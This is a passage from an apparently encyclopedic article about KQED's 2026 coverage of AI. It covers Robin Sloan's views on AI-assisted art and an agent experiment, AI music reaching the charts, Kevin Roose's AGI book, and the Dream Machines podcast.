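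He turned for an explanation to Max Kreminski's paper *The Dearth of the Author*, which describes AI-assisted writing as "sparse in expressive intent" when the user makes few creative decisions for the amount of text produced. A novelist makes thousands of small choices in a chapter, while someone who types a one-line request makes perhaps three and the model fills in the rest with whatever is likely. The argument is more about short requests than about machines, and Sloan expects artists to find ways to make more of the decisions themselves. He eventually found some art in one of the scenes by walking past its edge until the picture broke down, much as Chiang's artists made art with a photocopier.

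In one of Sloan's own experiments, an agent did better at research than at design, almost exactly as Madrigal would have predicted. In October 2026, Sloan asked it for an illustrated report on the use of boxes and grids in print design. The agent found the banzuke, a Japanese ranking sheet for sumo wrestlers, which he was sure he wouldn't have found alone. Its own design ideas included "nothing I'd ever actually use", although rejecting them helped him discover what he wanted. The experiment is limited evidence for Madrigal's view, because Sloan is his friend, shares much of his taste, and knew which ideas came from a machine.

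Music fits the rule less well. KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?*, from another of the station's programmes, reports that AI-generated acts were getting record deals and top places on Billboard charts. Flora Lichtman, presenting Science Friday, thought that AI music was no longer a novelty and had real fans. Plenty of bad songs have charted, so a chart position shows only that people will listen to a song. Even so, if "very bad at making art" meant that nobody would want the results, it was wrong.

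### Roose, AGI and *Dream Machines*

By the autumn, Forum was covering much larger claims about AI. In *How to Parse Escalating Warnings About AI*, Kim and Smith (2026) announced a discussion for 16 September, hosted by Mina Kim, on whether to be alarmed. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, and nearly 1,400 AI workers had signed a letter asking for government oversight. Zeff was a guest again, with Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

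Roose returned to Madrigal's Forum on 6 October with a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, about the race to build a superintelligence. He had come on in December 2022 to discuss a new chatbot. He also had a show about AI coming to NPR, which he and Casey Newton had discussed with Inskeep (2026) in *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI*. Madrigal shares the byline on the Forum announcement with Grace Won.

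KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) calls AGI both the holy grail of machine-learning researchers and the source of their biggest fears. It contrasts ordinary AI, which can find a recipe, summarise a contract or explain how a car works, with AGI, which can write its own recipe, draft the contract and drive the car. This contrast is easy to remember but defines AGI poorly. ChatGPT could write a recipe and draft a passable contract in 2022, and driverless taxis were already familiar in San Francisco, so a listener who took the examples literally might conclude that AGI had mostly arrived some years ago. The hard part is building one system that can do all of these things and nearly everything else.

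*Dream Machines*, which began in August 2026, has more of Madrigal's own opinions. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Dream Machines revs up* that the podcast grew out of text messages between the two hosts, and was proud that it was independent of the industry. KQED says the Krishnan Shah Family, Dorothy Marsh and other members of the station funded it. In the first episode, KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, Madrigal told Newitz, a journalist and novelist, that he found this boom "a little more thrilling" than social media or the rush to build an Uber for everything. He had assumed that nothing could use language this well without being conscious, and "it just turns out actually that does work". This assumes that the models aren't conscious, which is the common view, but their fluency can't settle the question either way. Newitz suggested that perhaps language had never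 been such a big deal. Madrigal also thought the political and economic mood was far grimmer than in the 1990s, and that meeting people in person had a new advantage, because you know you aren't dealing with "AI slop". KQED broadcast parts of the conversation on 2 November in its *Dream Machines Radio Special*.
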